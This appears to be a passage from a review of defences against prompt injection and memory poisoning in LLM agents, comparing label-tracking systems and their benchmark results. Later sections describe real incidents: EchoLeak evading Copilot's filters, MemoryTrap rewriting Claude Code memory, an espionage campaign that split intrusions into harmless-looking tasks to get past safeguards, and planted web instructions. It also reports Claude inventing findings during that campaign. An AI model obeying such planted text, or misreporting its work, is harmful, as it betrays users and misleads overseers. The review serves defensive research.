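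| Web page | Public | Untrusted |
| Whole context | Secret | Untrusted |

The payment tool requires trusted input, so the check blocks any payment, even if the web page was only a weather forecast. The check also blocks an email to an outside address, because that address may receive only public data. The agent could still save a private note if the operator lets notes contain secret and untrusted text.

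Text from an untrusted page keeps its untrusted label when it is reworded or summarized, so labels can preserve the source information that compaction often loses. The software must also label decisions. If an agent cancels a booking because a web page forecasts rain, the cancellation depends on untrusted data, even though the booking number came from the user.

### FIDES, CaMeL and SPA

FIDES, which Costa and co-authors published in 2025, keeps a label for the agent's running context. Each time the planner (the model that chooses the next action) reads a tool result, FIDES combines the result's label with the context's label. Before each tool call, it checks the labels of the context and the arguments against the tool's policy. FIDES can also give untrusted text to a quarantined model, a second model that cannot call tools and only returns values. This keeps the text itself out of the planner's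 context.

In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a planner that never reads untrusted data turns the user's request into a program. An interpreter runs the program and calls a quarantined model whenever a step requires reading untrusted text. A hostile web page therefore can't add a payment to the program, but it could still supply a false account number for a payment the user wanted. To prevent this, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and a policy for each tool checks those records. These policies can be more detailed than a pair of labels, but Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on someone writing each policy correctly.

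SPA, which Girrens and Wang released in August 2026, also plans in advance and adds labels that survive from one query to the next. It handles each query in five steps:

1. The planner reads the request, the list of tools, and descriptions of results stored from earlier queries. It does not read the stored results themselves.
2. It writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, sending text to a quarantined model, displaying output, branching and looping.
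3. A checker works out the label of every value in the plan. If any tool call breaks the rules, it rejects the whole plan. If only a displayed item does, it hides that item.
4. An interpreter carries out the plan exactly as written.
5. The software stores each result with its label and a description, and restores the label when a later query retrieves the result.

The checker can evaluate a plan before any tool runs because each tool's policy sets the minimum secrecy and maximum trust of its output in advance. If the checker rejects the plan, the query ends and the planner cannot try again, because hostile content could influence a second plan through feedback on the first.

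In the invoice case, the stored account number would still be untrusted on Tuesday, so SPA would block the payment. But a genuine invoice from the same inbox would have the same label, so SPA would block that payment too.

### What strict enforcement costs

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on 949 combinations of a task and an attack. They also split each task into two to five linked queries, so that later queries needed results from earlier ones.

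| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single queries | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single queries | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Linked queries | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked queries | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Label checks cut attack success to 0% on single queries and 0.2% on linked ones. The rate was already low without them because the planner fixed its plan before any tool ran and could not read stored results. The four attacks that succeeded on single queries without checks all targeted the same banking task. On linked queries with checks, AgentDojo counted two attacks on travel tasks as successes even though the checker had rejected the plan. Those two probably account for the entire 0.2%.

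The loss of usefulness was much larger. With checks on, SPA completed 44–45% fewer tasks. On single queries, the share of plans that reached execution fell from about 81% to about 37%, mostly because the checker refused to pass untrusted tool output to tools that required trusted input. These refusals follow the policy correctly, but many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on something it has read.

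The linked queries are a weak test of delayed attacks through memory. Even with the label checks off and the planner allowed to read stored results, Girrens and Wang found that only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that AgentDojo's attack barely tests this route, because most of the planted instructions never reached a later plan. SPA's labels may well stop a better-designed delayed attack, but this experiment can't show that.

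### Why labels spread

Under the combination rule, secrecy can only rise and trust can only fall. Suppose each tool call has a 20% chance of returning untrusted text, independently of the others. After ten calls, the chance that the running context is still trusted is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

After enough calls, almost every context is untrusted, so the agent can do very little. Researchers call this label creep. Memory makes it worse, because a label from one session can restrict the next.

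Isolation is one way to slow the spread. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system in which agents act by writing Haskell programs. An agent can start a subagent to read untrusted text and return its result as a sealed value. The main agent can pass that value to a tool without opening it, so the main agent's label stays the same. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, which can't use tools, ELBA's subagent can make any call that its labels still permit.

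Another option is to check each argument separately. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) compared this with labelling the whole context in 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted text, covering payments, emails, file access and web requests. Labelling the whole context blocked all 13 legitimate actions. Checking each argument let nine of them complete and still blocked every value the attacker supplied. In some cases, the software replaced the attacker's value with one from a trusted bill, which only works if the application has such a bill.

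Developers can also use endorsement, an explicit decision to treat a value as trusted despite its source. For example, a quarantined model might sort an untrusted email into one of eight categories, and the software could endorse the category. An attacker who wrote the email may control which category the model picks, but that choice conveys at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. This is probably harmless if the category only becomes the subject line of a reply, but not if it determines which of eight suppliers to pay.

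### Estimating what influenced an action

The combination rule assumes that everything an agent has read may have influenced what it does next. If software could estimate the actual influence, it could drop the labels of text that didn't matter. It would have to recognise text the model had reworded, and detect when a document changed the agent's choice of action even though none of the document's words appear in the output.

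*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which tries to trace how untrusted text influences an agent's tool calls. It analyzes finished runs, so it can show how a breach happened but doesn't block it. NeuroTaint first compares the arguments of a sensitive tool call with earlier untrusted text, looking for exact matches, shared wording and similar meaning. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call had the untrusted text been neutral. It also keeps its records between sessions, so it can trace a memory back to a document from days earlier.

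Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they created across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted text influenced a sensitive action in 200 of the scenarios. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. A baseline based on FIDES detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms, which is no better than guessing. However, FIDES is designed to block any action that untrusted data might have influenced, and this benchmark counts it as an error to flag an action that the data did not actually influence.

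In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, the text had changed too much for the software to match it to its source. A miss in an audit leaves a gap in the explanation, but if a system used the same estimates to remove labels, each miss could let a forbidden action through.

MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's system, uses estimates of influence to block actions. It signs each memory with its writer's cryptographic key and records which earlier memories or documents the new one drew on, with a weight from 0 to 1 for how strongly each influenced it. The new memory gets the least trusted label among the sources whose weight exceeds a threshold. A summary of an outside document can therefore stay untrusted even though the agent wrote and signed it.

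In a scripted test with three types of memory poisoning, signatures alone stopped one type, in which an unregistered writer had planted the memory. The full MemLineage system stopped all three. The scripts fix both the attack and the agent's response, so the test shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would succeed in practice. Tests with live models were small. Without a defence, a planted document led GPT-5.3-Codex to make a sensitive tool call in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage, this happened in none.

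The protection also depends on the weights. Suppose the first link in a chain of summaries has a weight of 0.9, and each further link is 0.7 times as strong. The fifth link then has a weight of

$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$$

With a threshold of 0.3, this link doesn't count, and by default MemLineage treats a memory with no strong links as trusted. The same happens if the software never records the link. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded source. According to Ouyang and Hou's analysis, that setting would also block one of their four harmless test tasks, in which the user had entered an instruction directly.

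### LLMbda's machine-checked guarantee

In LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' small programming language for agents, every value has a label and every operation passes labels on, so the language doesn't need to estimate influence. Garby and colleagues proved a security guarantee for all programs in the language, including those that a model writes while the agent is running. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, which also covers the interpreter that calls the model.

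The guarantee is a form of noninterference. For secrecy, it compares two runs whose inputs differ only in data that an observer may not read. The results that the observer can read must have the same probabilities in both runs, apart from differences due to runs that don't finish, for instance because a label check stopped them. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities $d_1$ and $d_2$, the statistical distance $\Delta$ between the observable results satisfies

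$$\Delta \le \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}$$

With $d_1 = 0.02$ and $d_2 = 0.04$, the distance is at most 0.03. The theorem also applies to trust, so changing an untrusted web page can affect the trusted results only within this limit.

Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor examining one run at a time cannot detect all violations of this kind without raising false alarms. LLMbda allows false alarms, so it blocks some programs that would not have leaked anything.

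CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found several leaks in it. When a program chooses between two branches because of a secret, CaMeL labels only the values that change in the branch the program takes. A value that stays the same keeps its public label, even though the lack of change can reveal the secret. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974. CaMeL also retries failed programs using code that runs outside its label tracking, so whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. CaMeL also treats untrusted text as trusted once it is inserted into a longer string.

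FIDES deliberately relaxes its tracking in two ways. It does not track secrets that leak through a choice between branches, and it has an option to let through values with only a few possibilities, which its developers left off in their own evaluation. Garby and colleagues consider both choices defensible but argue that an auditor cannot tell from a given run whether a value that got through was an intended exception or a leak.

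Randori, an agent built to test LLMbda, first runs its code in a simulated environment, where error messages contain no outside data, and then runs the finished code with the real tools. The test comprised 1,296 attacked runs, covering AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with nine attacks each, on three models with three repetitions. Randori resisted the attack in all but two runs.

In both failures, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the contents before reading them. When Garby and colleagues disabled endorsement, the label check blocked the attack, but it would also block the payment if the file were genuine.

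The headline number overstates how hard the test was for the labels. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would not include. Planning in advance generally stops those attacks without any labels. The other 47 pairs, which account for 423 of the 1,296 runs, are more informative and include both failures.

With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, while CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. This suggests that label checks don't have to halve an agent's completion rate, but the test had only 16 tasks, and the margins of error were about 19 to 27 percentage points. Randori also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. Endorsement accounts for some of Randori's advantage, since turning it off lowered the completion rate from 75% to 62.5% in a test with Qwen3.7-plus.

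Endorsement also weakens the guarantee, because the model that writes the plan decides which untrusted data to treat as trusted. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets, but a plan can still endorse a false account number.

### Whether AgentDojo still separates the designs

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The suite pairs 21 tasks with five attack goals, for 105 combinations. With both systems, every model resisted all 105 attacks, even without policy checks, in each of three attack wordings. CaMeL still kept its planner away from untrusted data in these runs, so its score doesn't depend on the model alone. But ELBA's perfect score suggests that these models have largely learned to ignore this kind of planted instruction.

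A perfect score on these attacks is therefore weak evidence for any label system that uses a strong model. The benchmark is still useful for some models and tasks, since a few attacks succeeded against CaMeL with its checks off in Garby and colleagues' banking tests. Attacks designed for a particular system can also do much better than fixed ones, as Yang and colleagues found when they tuned hostile text to each memory system.

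To test the label checks without relying on the model to resist the attack, Zhou and colleagues changed ELBA so that any subagent that read a planted instruction received only that text as its prompt. This simulates a model the attacker already controls. They attacked each model in 735 runs with label checks and 735 without.

| Model | Attacks resisted, checks off | Attacks resisted, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
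|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Up to 42% of attacks succeeded with the checks off, and none succeeded with them on. AgentDojo's scoring program counted 29 attacks as successful in tests with the checks on, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed them by hand and found no security violations. This is much better evidence for labels than the ordinary benchmark score, because it shows that labels can contain an agent already following the attacker. However, it covers only ELBA and the Slack tasks, and Zhou and colleagues did not test CaMeL this way.

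These checks also make agents less useful. Without attacks, ELBA completed 14 to 18 of the 21 tasks with checks off, depending on the model, and 8 to 10 with them on. CaMeL's score fell from 13–17 to 4–6. Some of this loss is hard to avoid because some tasks require the agent to act on content from outsiders.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using strict checks to reduce the number of actions users must approve. An application could run whatever the labels allow and ask the user about the rest. But SPA's checker rejected about half of all plans, so users of a system that strict would still face many requests.

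### Hostile users and harm in words

All these experiments test attacks that arrive through outside content. SPA labels the user's request as trusted, and values that the planner copies from it into a plan inherit that label. If the user is steering the conversation towards a breach, their hostile messages get the most permissive label. Treating users as untrusted would block almost everything, since every plan starts from a user's request.

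Girrens and Wang's rules allow an operator to use more than two levels of trust. A bank, for example, might trust customers enough to change their own address but not to issue a refund. Such levels would limit what a manipulative customer could get an agent to do, but they are mostly ordinary access control. Like the Chinese Wall rule, they don't help when a chatbot's permitted answers, drawn from general knowledge, add up to a forbidden one.

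Labels also don't indicate whether a statement is true or harmful. An agent asked to summarise hotel reviews has to repeat what strangers wrote, including any lies. If the operator hid all untrusted text from the user, the agent couldn't summarise reviews. Garby and colleagues report that in CaMeL's original evaluation, AgentDojo counted one such case as a successful attack because the agent had quoted the planted text in its answer, though it had taken no forbidden action. Any harm would have come from the user believing the text, and to prevent that, a checker has to judge what the text says.

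## Incidents and observations from deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote both the attack and the test. Evidence from deployed products comes in three kinds. Researchers sometimes demonstrate an attack on a live product, which shows that the attack was possible. Companies sometimes confirm that real attackers misused a product. Some companies have also counted suspicious text or banned accounts across many systems, and these counts give some idea of how common attempts are but rarely of how many succeed.

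### Demonstrations on live products

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that retrieves a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. The flaw put anything in Copilot's context at risk. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that an outsider could have used it to steal data by sending a single email, without the victim clicking on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, that Microsoft finished its fix in May, and that Aim Labs published its findings on June 11.

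Microsoft confirmed the flaw, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it operates the service, but it also has an interest in saying that nobody exploited the flaw.

Copilot already had guardrails against this kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral describe how the email evaded a prompt-injection classifier and then a link filter. One success by skilled researchers is little evidence of how often those guardrails fail, but it shows that a single attack could defeat both.

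The programmer Simon Willison had already seen similar attacks on about a dozen products. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, he attributes them to a combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. This suggests a defence that doesn't depend on recognising the hostile text. Secrecy labels like those in FIDES could stop company data from being sent to an outside address, but they would have to cover every way out, including links in the assistant's replies.

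MemoryTrap, which Cisco disclosed in 2026, affected memory in Anthropic's Claude Code. If a developer let the agent install software from an untrusted project, that software could rewrite the agent's memory files. In the version Cisco tested, the first 200 lines of those files went into the system prompt, and the model treated them as the user's instructions. The changes persisted across sessions, projects and restarts. In one test, the agent advised storing a secret key in the project's source code without a security warning.

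Anthropic's fix in version 2.1.50 removed user memories from the system prompt, which Cisco reports greatly reduces the problem. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including any scripts running under it, and that users are responsible for vetting the software they install.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable, because hostile software with the user's permissions could do plenty of damage without touching the agent's memory. But poisoned memory also lets an attacker give the developer bad advice through an assistant the developer trusts, long after the hostile software is installed. This is hard to prevent by recording who wrote each memory, since a script running under the user's account can look just like the user.

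Some accounts of MemoryTrap go further than the demonstration. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes a poisoned memory spreading between users. Cisco's disclosure mentions that insecure practices could reach teammates, but the tests it describes involve one user's agent. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* presents the case as a clear example of memory poisoning, but its author worked on the Cisco research, so it is not independent confirmation.

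TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also warns that a well-known set of laboratory success rates were measured under idealised conditions.

### An intrusion campaign split into harmless-looking tasks

The clearest confirmed misuse involves a hostile user. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

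The attackers built software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results across sessions. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Liao and colleagues studied this kind of decomposition, but here the model carried out actions as well as answering questions.

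Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude hampered the attackers by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

The role-play worked at first, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic does not say how long the campaign had run by then or which signal led to its detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier and to investigate operations spread over many accounts or systems.

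This is good evidence that checks on single requests can miss an attack that is split across many requests but becomes apparent from a longer record. It is weaker evidence about how well a monitor can interpret that record, because at its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is unusual whatever the requests contain. An attacker who sent requests more slowly would not stand out in this way.

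Even a monitor with the whole history could not have determined from the text alone whether the target had agreed to the intrusion. Security firms break into their clients' networks with permission, and an authorised test can involve the same commands as a crime. A provider could ask for proof of permission before allowing such work, much as a company can check an invoice against its list of suppliers' accounts.

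Anthropic is the only source for most of these details, and it does not name the victims. Its later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that the same method has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals. Anthropic describes the published cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical misuse, so they show that the method has spread but not how common it is.

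In one of the later cases, criminals stole a company's keys for an AI service from one of its software suppliers, then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen credentials make it hard to link activity to the right person.

### Companies that plant recommendations in memory

Ordinary businesses have also tried to influence assistants' memories. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that open the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The visible purpose is to summarise the page, but the request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

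Microsoft looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The post's introduction gives "over 50" prompts and 14 industries, while the detailed findings give 50 prompts and "more than a dozen" industries. Secondary accounts that report 50 prompts from 31 companies are accurate, but an AI-generated summary on the OECD's website, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), misreports the number of prompts as "over 50 companies".

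These figures count attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It says that the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in Copilot. It shows an assistant saving a made-up website as a trusted source, so the technique worked at least in that illustration. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a bad contract on a poisoned assistant's advice, are hypothetical.

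The count is weak evidence of how common the practice is. Fifty distinct prompts could have reached a few people or millions, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many AI links it examined in total. The sample also comes from email, although most of the buttons were on websites.

Every case involved a real business, and freely available tools make such buttons easy to add. Some of these businesses may have regarded the buttons as ordinary marketing. That makes the rule harder to write, because a user might want an assistant to remember a useful website, and the request can be worded the same way whether or not the user wants it.

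The request from these buttons appears in the user's input box, so the application may treat it as the user's own words. A system such as SPA, which trusts the user's query, would then give the company's text its most trusted label. The application could avoid this by labelling text from a link as untrusted, or by asking the user before it saves a memory from such a request. Microsoft advises users to inspect their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, which depends on people doing so regularly.

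### Instructions planted on web pages

In a 2026 survey, Google searched the public web for text written to instruct AI systems. It used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2–3 billion pages. Google first used software to find common phrases, then used Gemini to classify each suspicious passage by purpose, and then had people review the results.

Most of the initial matches were harmless, because they came from research papers, blog posts and teaching material about prompt injection. Pramod and colleagues found the same problem with monitors that judge what a conversation contains.

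The instructions that really were aimed at AI systems had several purposes:

- pranks, such as changing an assistant's tone
- guidance on how to summarise the page
- promotion of the website's own business
- attempts to keep AI agents away
- theft of data or destruction of files

Google found few attempts to steal data, and those were unsophisticated. It gave an example of a destructive instruction, which it considered unlikely to succeed. Many of the harmful attempts seemed to come from individual website owners who were experimenting or playing pranks.

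The most quoted result is that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the underlying numbers, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also does not say whether it adjusted for snapshot size, and a snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion. The survey leaves out most social media and could miss instructions with unusual wording.

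The security company Forcepoint ran its own search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but that Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggests some people were using shared tools.

Stronger evidence of criminal intent came in July 2026, when Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described malicious websites that impersonated legitimate services and contained instructions for AI agents. According to SC Media, one group of sites tried to get agents to make small payments, for example to settle supposed copyright disputes. Another site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried unsuccessfully to make AI models treat it as genuine.

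Criminals have also started selling tools for such attacks. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint found them offered by subscription on closed forums. The advertisements suggest that sellers expect demand, but they don't show that the tools work or that anyone has used them successfully.

Together, these reports give good reason to take planted instructions seriously outside the laboratory, but little evidence that such attacks were already causing widespread losses. An experiment can measure how often an agent obeys hostile text, but a survey of web pages does not show which agents read the text or what they did next.

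### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

An operator's safeguards can also fail without any planted text. After reports of people using ChatGPT during acute mental health crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal thoughts, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

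OpenAI's statement is an unusually direct admission from a company with access to real conversations. It agrees with the laboratory finding that models follow instructions less reliably over many turns. But OpenAI gave no failure rate and did not say how much of the problem came from conversation length. A person's situation can also become more serious during a long conversation, making later replies harder to get right.

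OpenAI made several changes over the next nine months. The following week, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which do more computation before answering. By October, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new test of long conversations. OpenAI had based the test on real situations and chosen examples likely to cause failures.

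OpenAI then turned to warning signs spread over separate conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A model writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The table gives the improvement in safe responses that OpenAI reported in May 2026.

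| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These gains are hard to interpret without the original scores, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. A score above 95% could not improve by half, so the May results must come from a different test or a different starting model than the October result. All the tests were internal and used difficult cases, so they do not measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

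The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent question as dangerous in a later conversation. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats, but rare mistakes of this kind would barely change an average over those chats.

Messages from people in crisis are also rare, so false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they would with Parloa's callers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 20 false alarms for every such message. OpenAI says it must accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

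### Incidents that never enter the record

This evidence includes only incidents that someone noticed and then published, and both steps favour certain cases. Researchers and security companies have reasons to publicise striking flaws, and several of the companies quoted here sell protection against them. Operators may have reasons to keep minor or embarrassing failures quiet.

Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found these accounts, so the analysis leaves out any misuse that neither detected. Better detection would raise the number of bans even if the amount of misuse stayed the same.

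Slow misuse is especially likely to be missing from incident records. Suppose attackers run 100 fast campaigns and 100 slow ones, and the provider detects 60 of the fast ones but only 5 of the slow ones. Fast campaigns would then seem 12 times as common as slow ones.

Poisoned memories can be even harder to trace because they may cause harm long after they are planted. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, points out that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker. A user who gets a biased recommendation may never connect it to a button they clicked a month earlier.

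An operator could estimate how much it misses by having a trusted team plant realistic test attacks in its own traffic. If the monitor caught 10 of 50 slow test attacks, its detection rate for that kind of attack would be about 20%. Thirty confirmed real cases would then suggest a total of about

$$\frac{30}{0.2} = 150$$

This estimate assumes that the test attacks are as hard to detect as real ones. Real attackers may use methods the team has not thought of, in which case the true number would be higher.

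## What standards bodies, developers and researchers conclude

Because incident records are incomplete, organisations that advise developers also rely on expert judgement. Experts often know about unpublished failures, but they can repeat one another's views, and many work for companies that sell defences. Their opinions are weaker evidence than measurements, though they show how practitioners build systems and what worries them.

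For its latest Top 10 risks for LLM applications, OWASP (2026) checked practitioners' opinions against thousands of real incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams defend hard against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk, or if victims often failed to realise that an injection had caused the harm.

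The list ranks risks, and a serious risk can be easy to control. Its categories also don't correspond to places where a check can run. SC Media reports that the top three are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency, which means giving an application more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. A developer can try to stop prompt injection in incoming text, in the accumulated context or at the tool call, so its first place doesn't show which check is hardest.

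### OWASP's entry on memory and context poisoning

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its entry ASI06 is Memory and Context Poisoning. *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by the list's co-lead (Sotiropoulos, 2026), defines this as poisoning an agent's document stores, memory or context window to plant false knowledge, bias its logic or trigger risky behaviour across sessions or agents. In one example, an attacker gets text into the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, which gives wrong answers weeks later.

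Memory poisoning differs from prompt injection mainly in how long the effect lasts. The co-lead of the ASI06 entry, who works at Cisco, argues in an article for OWASP that corrupted context is dangerous because it remains available and shapes later decisions. According to Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06*, a poisoned memory persists after the session ends, while an ordinary injection disappears. The two categories overlap more than this suggests. Sotiropoulos includes short-term context in ASI06, although it lasts no longer than an ordinary injection, and an attacker can use an injected instruction to make an agent store a false memory.

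OWASP recommends nine kinds of control, according to Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, a software developer's account of applying them to a personal health-data assistant. They include:

- encrypting stored data and restricting who can access it
- scanning new memories and model outputs for malicious or sensitive content before saving them
- keeping users' sessions and different subject areas separate
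- accepting only authenticated, curated sources and limiting how long data stays
- recording where entries came from and looking for suspicious updates
- preventing the agent from automatically saving its own output as trusted memory

The last of these addresses a problem Yang and colleagues measured, in which an agent acts on a planted memory and then stores a second one.

Some of these controls are much easier to apply than others. Velida's database encrypted everything by default, and each conversation had its own partition. But the assistant saved messages without scanning them, kept conversations indefinitely and had no alerts for unusual activity. Velida proposes starting with a scan for a few suspicious phrases, which would miss a false statement in ordinary language. Velida also suggests an AI classifier, which would face the same difficulties as the detectors that read whole conversations.

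Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes OWASP's reference implementation, an open-source program that screens every read from and write to memory. It uses cryptographic fingerprints to detect tampering and looks for signs of prompt injection. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* likewise recommends checking for tampering at every read, and keeping past versions for investigators to examine. Like the fingerprints that Giovanny and colleagues tested, these tampering checks miss an entry that was false from the start.

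Companies that sell memory products interpret the problem differently. The central rule in Zep's *Memory security best practices* is that memory is evidence for a decision and never permission to act, which leaves customers to decide which actions can run. memnode, which promotes its own memory layer, describes memory with tracked provenance as OWASP's "core defense" and as exactly what an auditable memory layer provides. Tracking sources is only one of nine controls in the recommendations that Velida quotes.

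### Why the SQL injection comparison misleads

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, has warned developers not to treat prompt injection as a new version of a familiar problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a database attack that is almost 30 years old.

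SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database may run it. The remedy is a parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a gap for the visitor's text and supplies that text separately. The database then treats the text as a value, even if it contains SQL.

A language model does not enforce a separation between instructions and data. David C gives the example of a recruiting system that uses a model to score a CV containing a hidden instruction from the candidate to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but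 neither guarantees that the model will ignore the hidden instruction.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Since developers cannot remove the confusion, David C advises them to limit what the model can do with safeguards in ordinary software, to avoid using a model where they can't accept the remaining risk, and to be suspicious of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

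David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. This rule came from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, an agent reading a stranger's email would lose access to the payment tool. In the invoice case, the software would also have to carry this restriction over from Monday to Tuesday.

The NCSC argument explains why a model cannot offer a guarantee, as Pant and colleagues try to do with their proof, but it doesn't predict how often a particular model will fail. David C is suitably cautious, writing that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave part of ASI06 unsolved, since false data such as the altered account number contains no instruction.

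### Whether developers expect to eliminate injection

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns an agent that operates a web browser, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI planned to find new attacks with an automated attacker, train the agent to resist them, and improve the safeguards around it.

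The Decoder objected that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility to users. People can learn to recognise a scam, but only the developer can repair the model. OpenAI does ask users to take some precautions, such as staying logged out of websites where possible and reading confirmation requests carefully.

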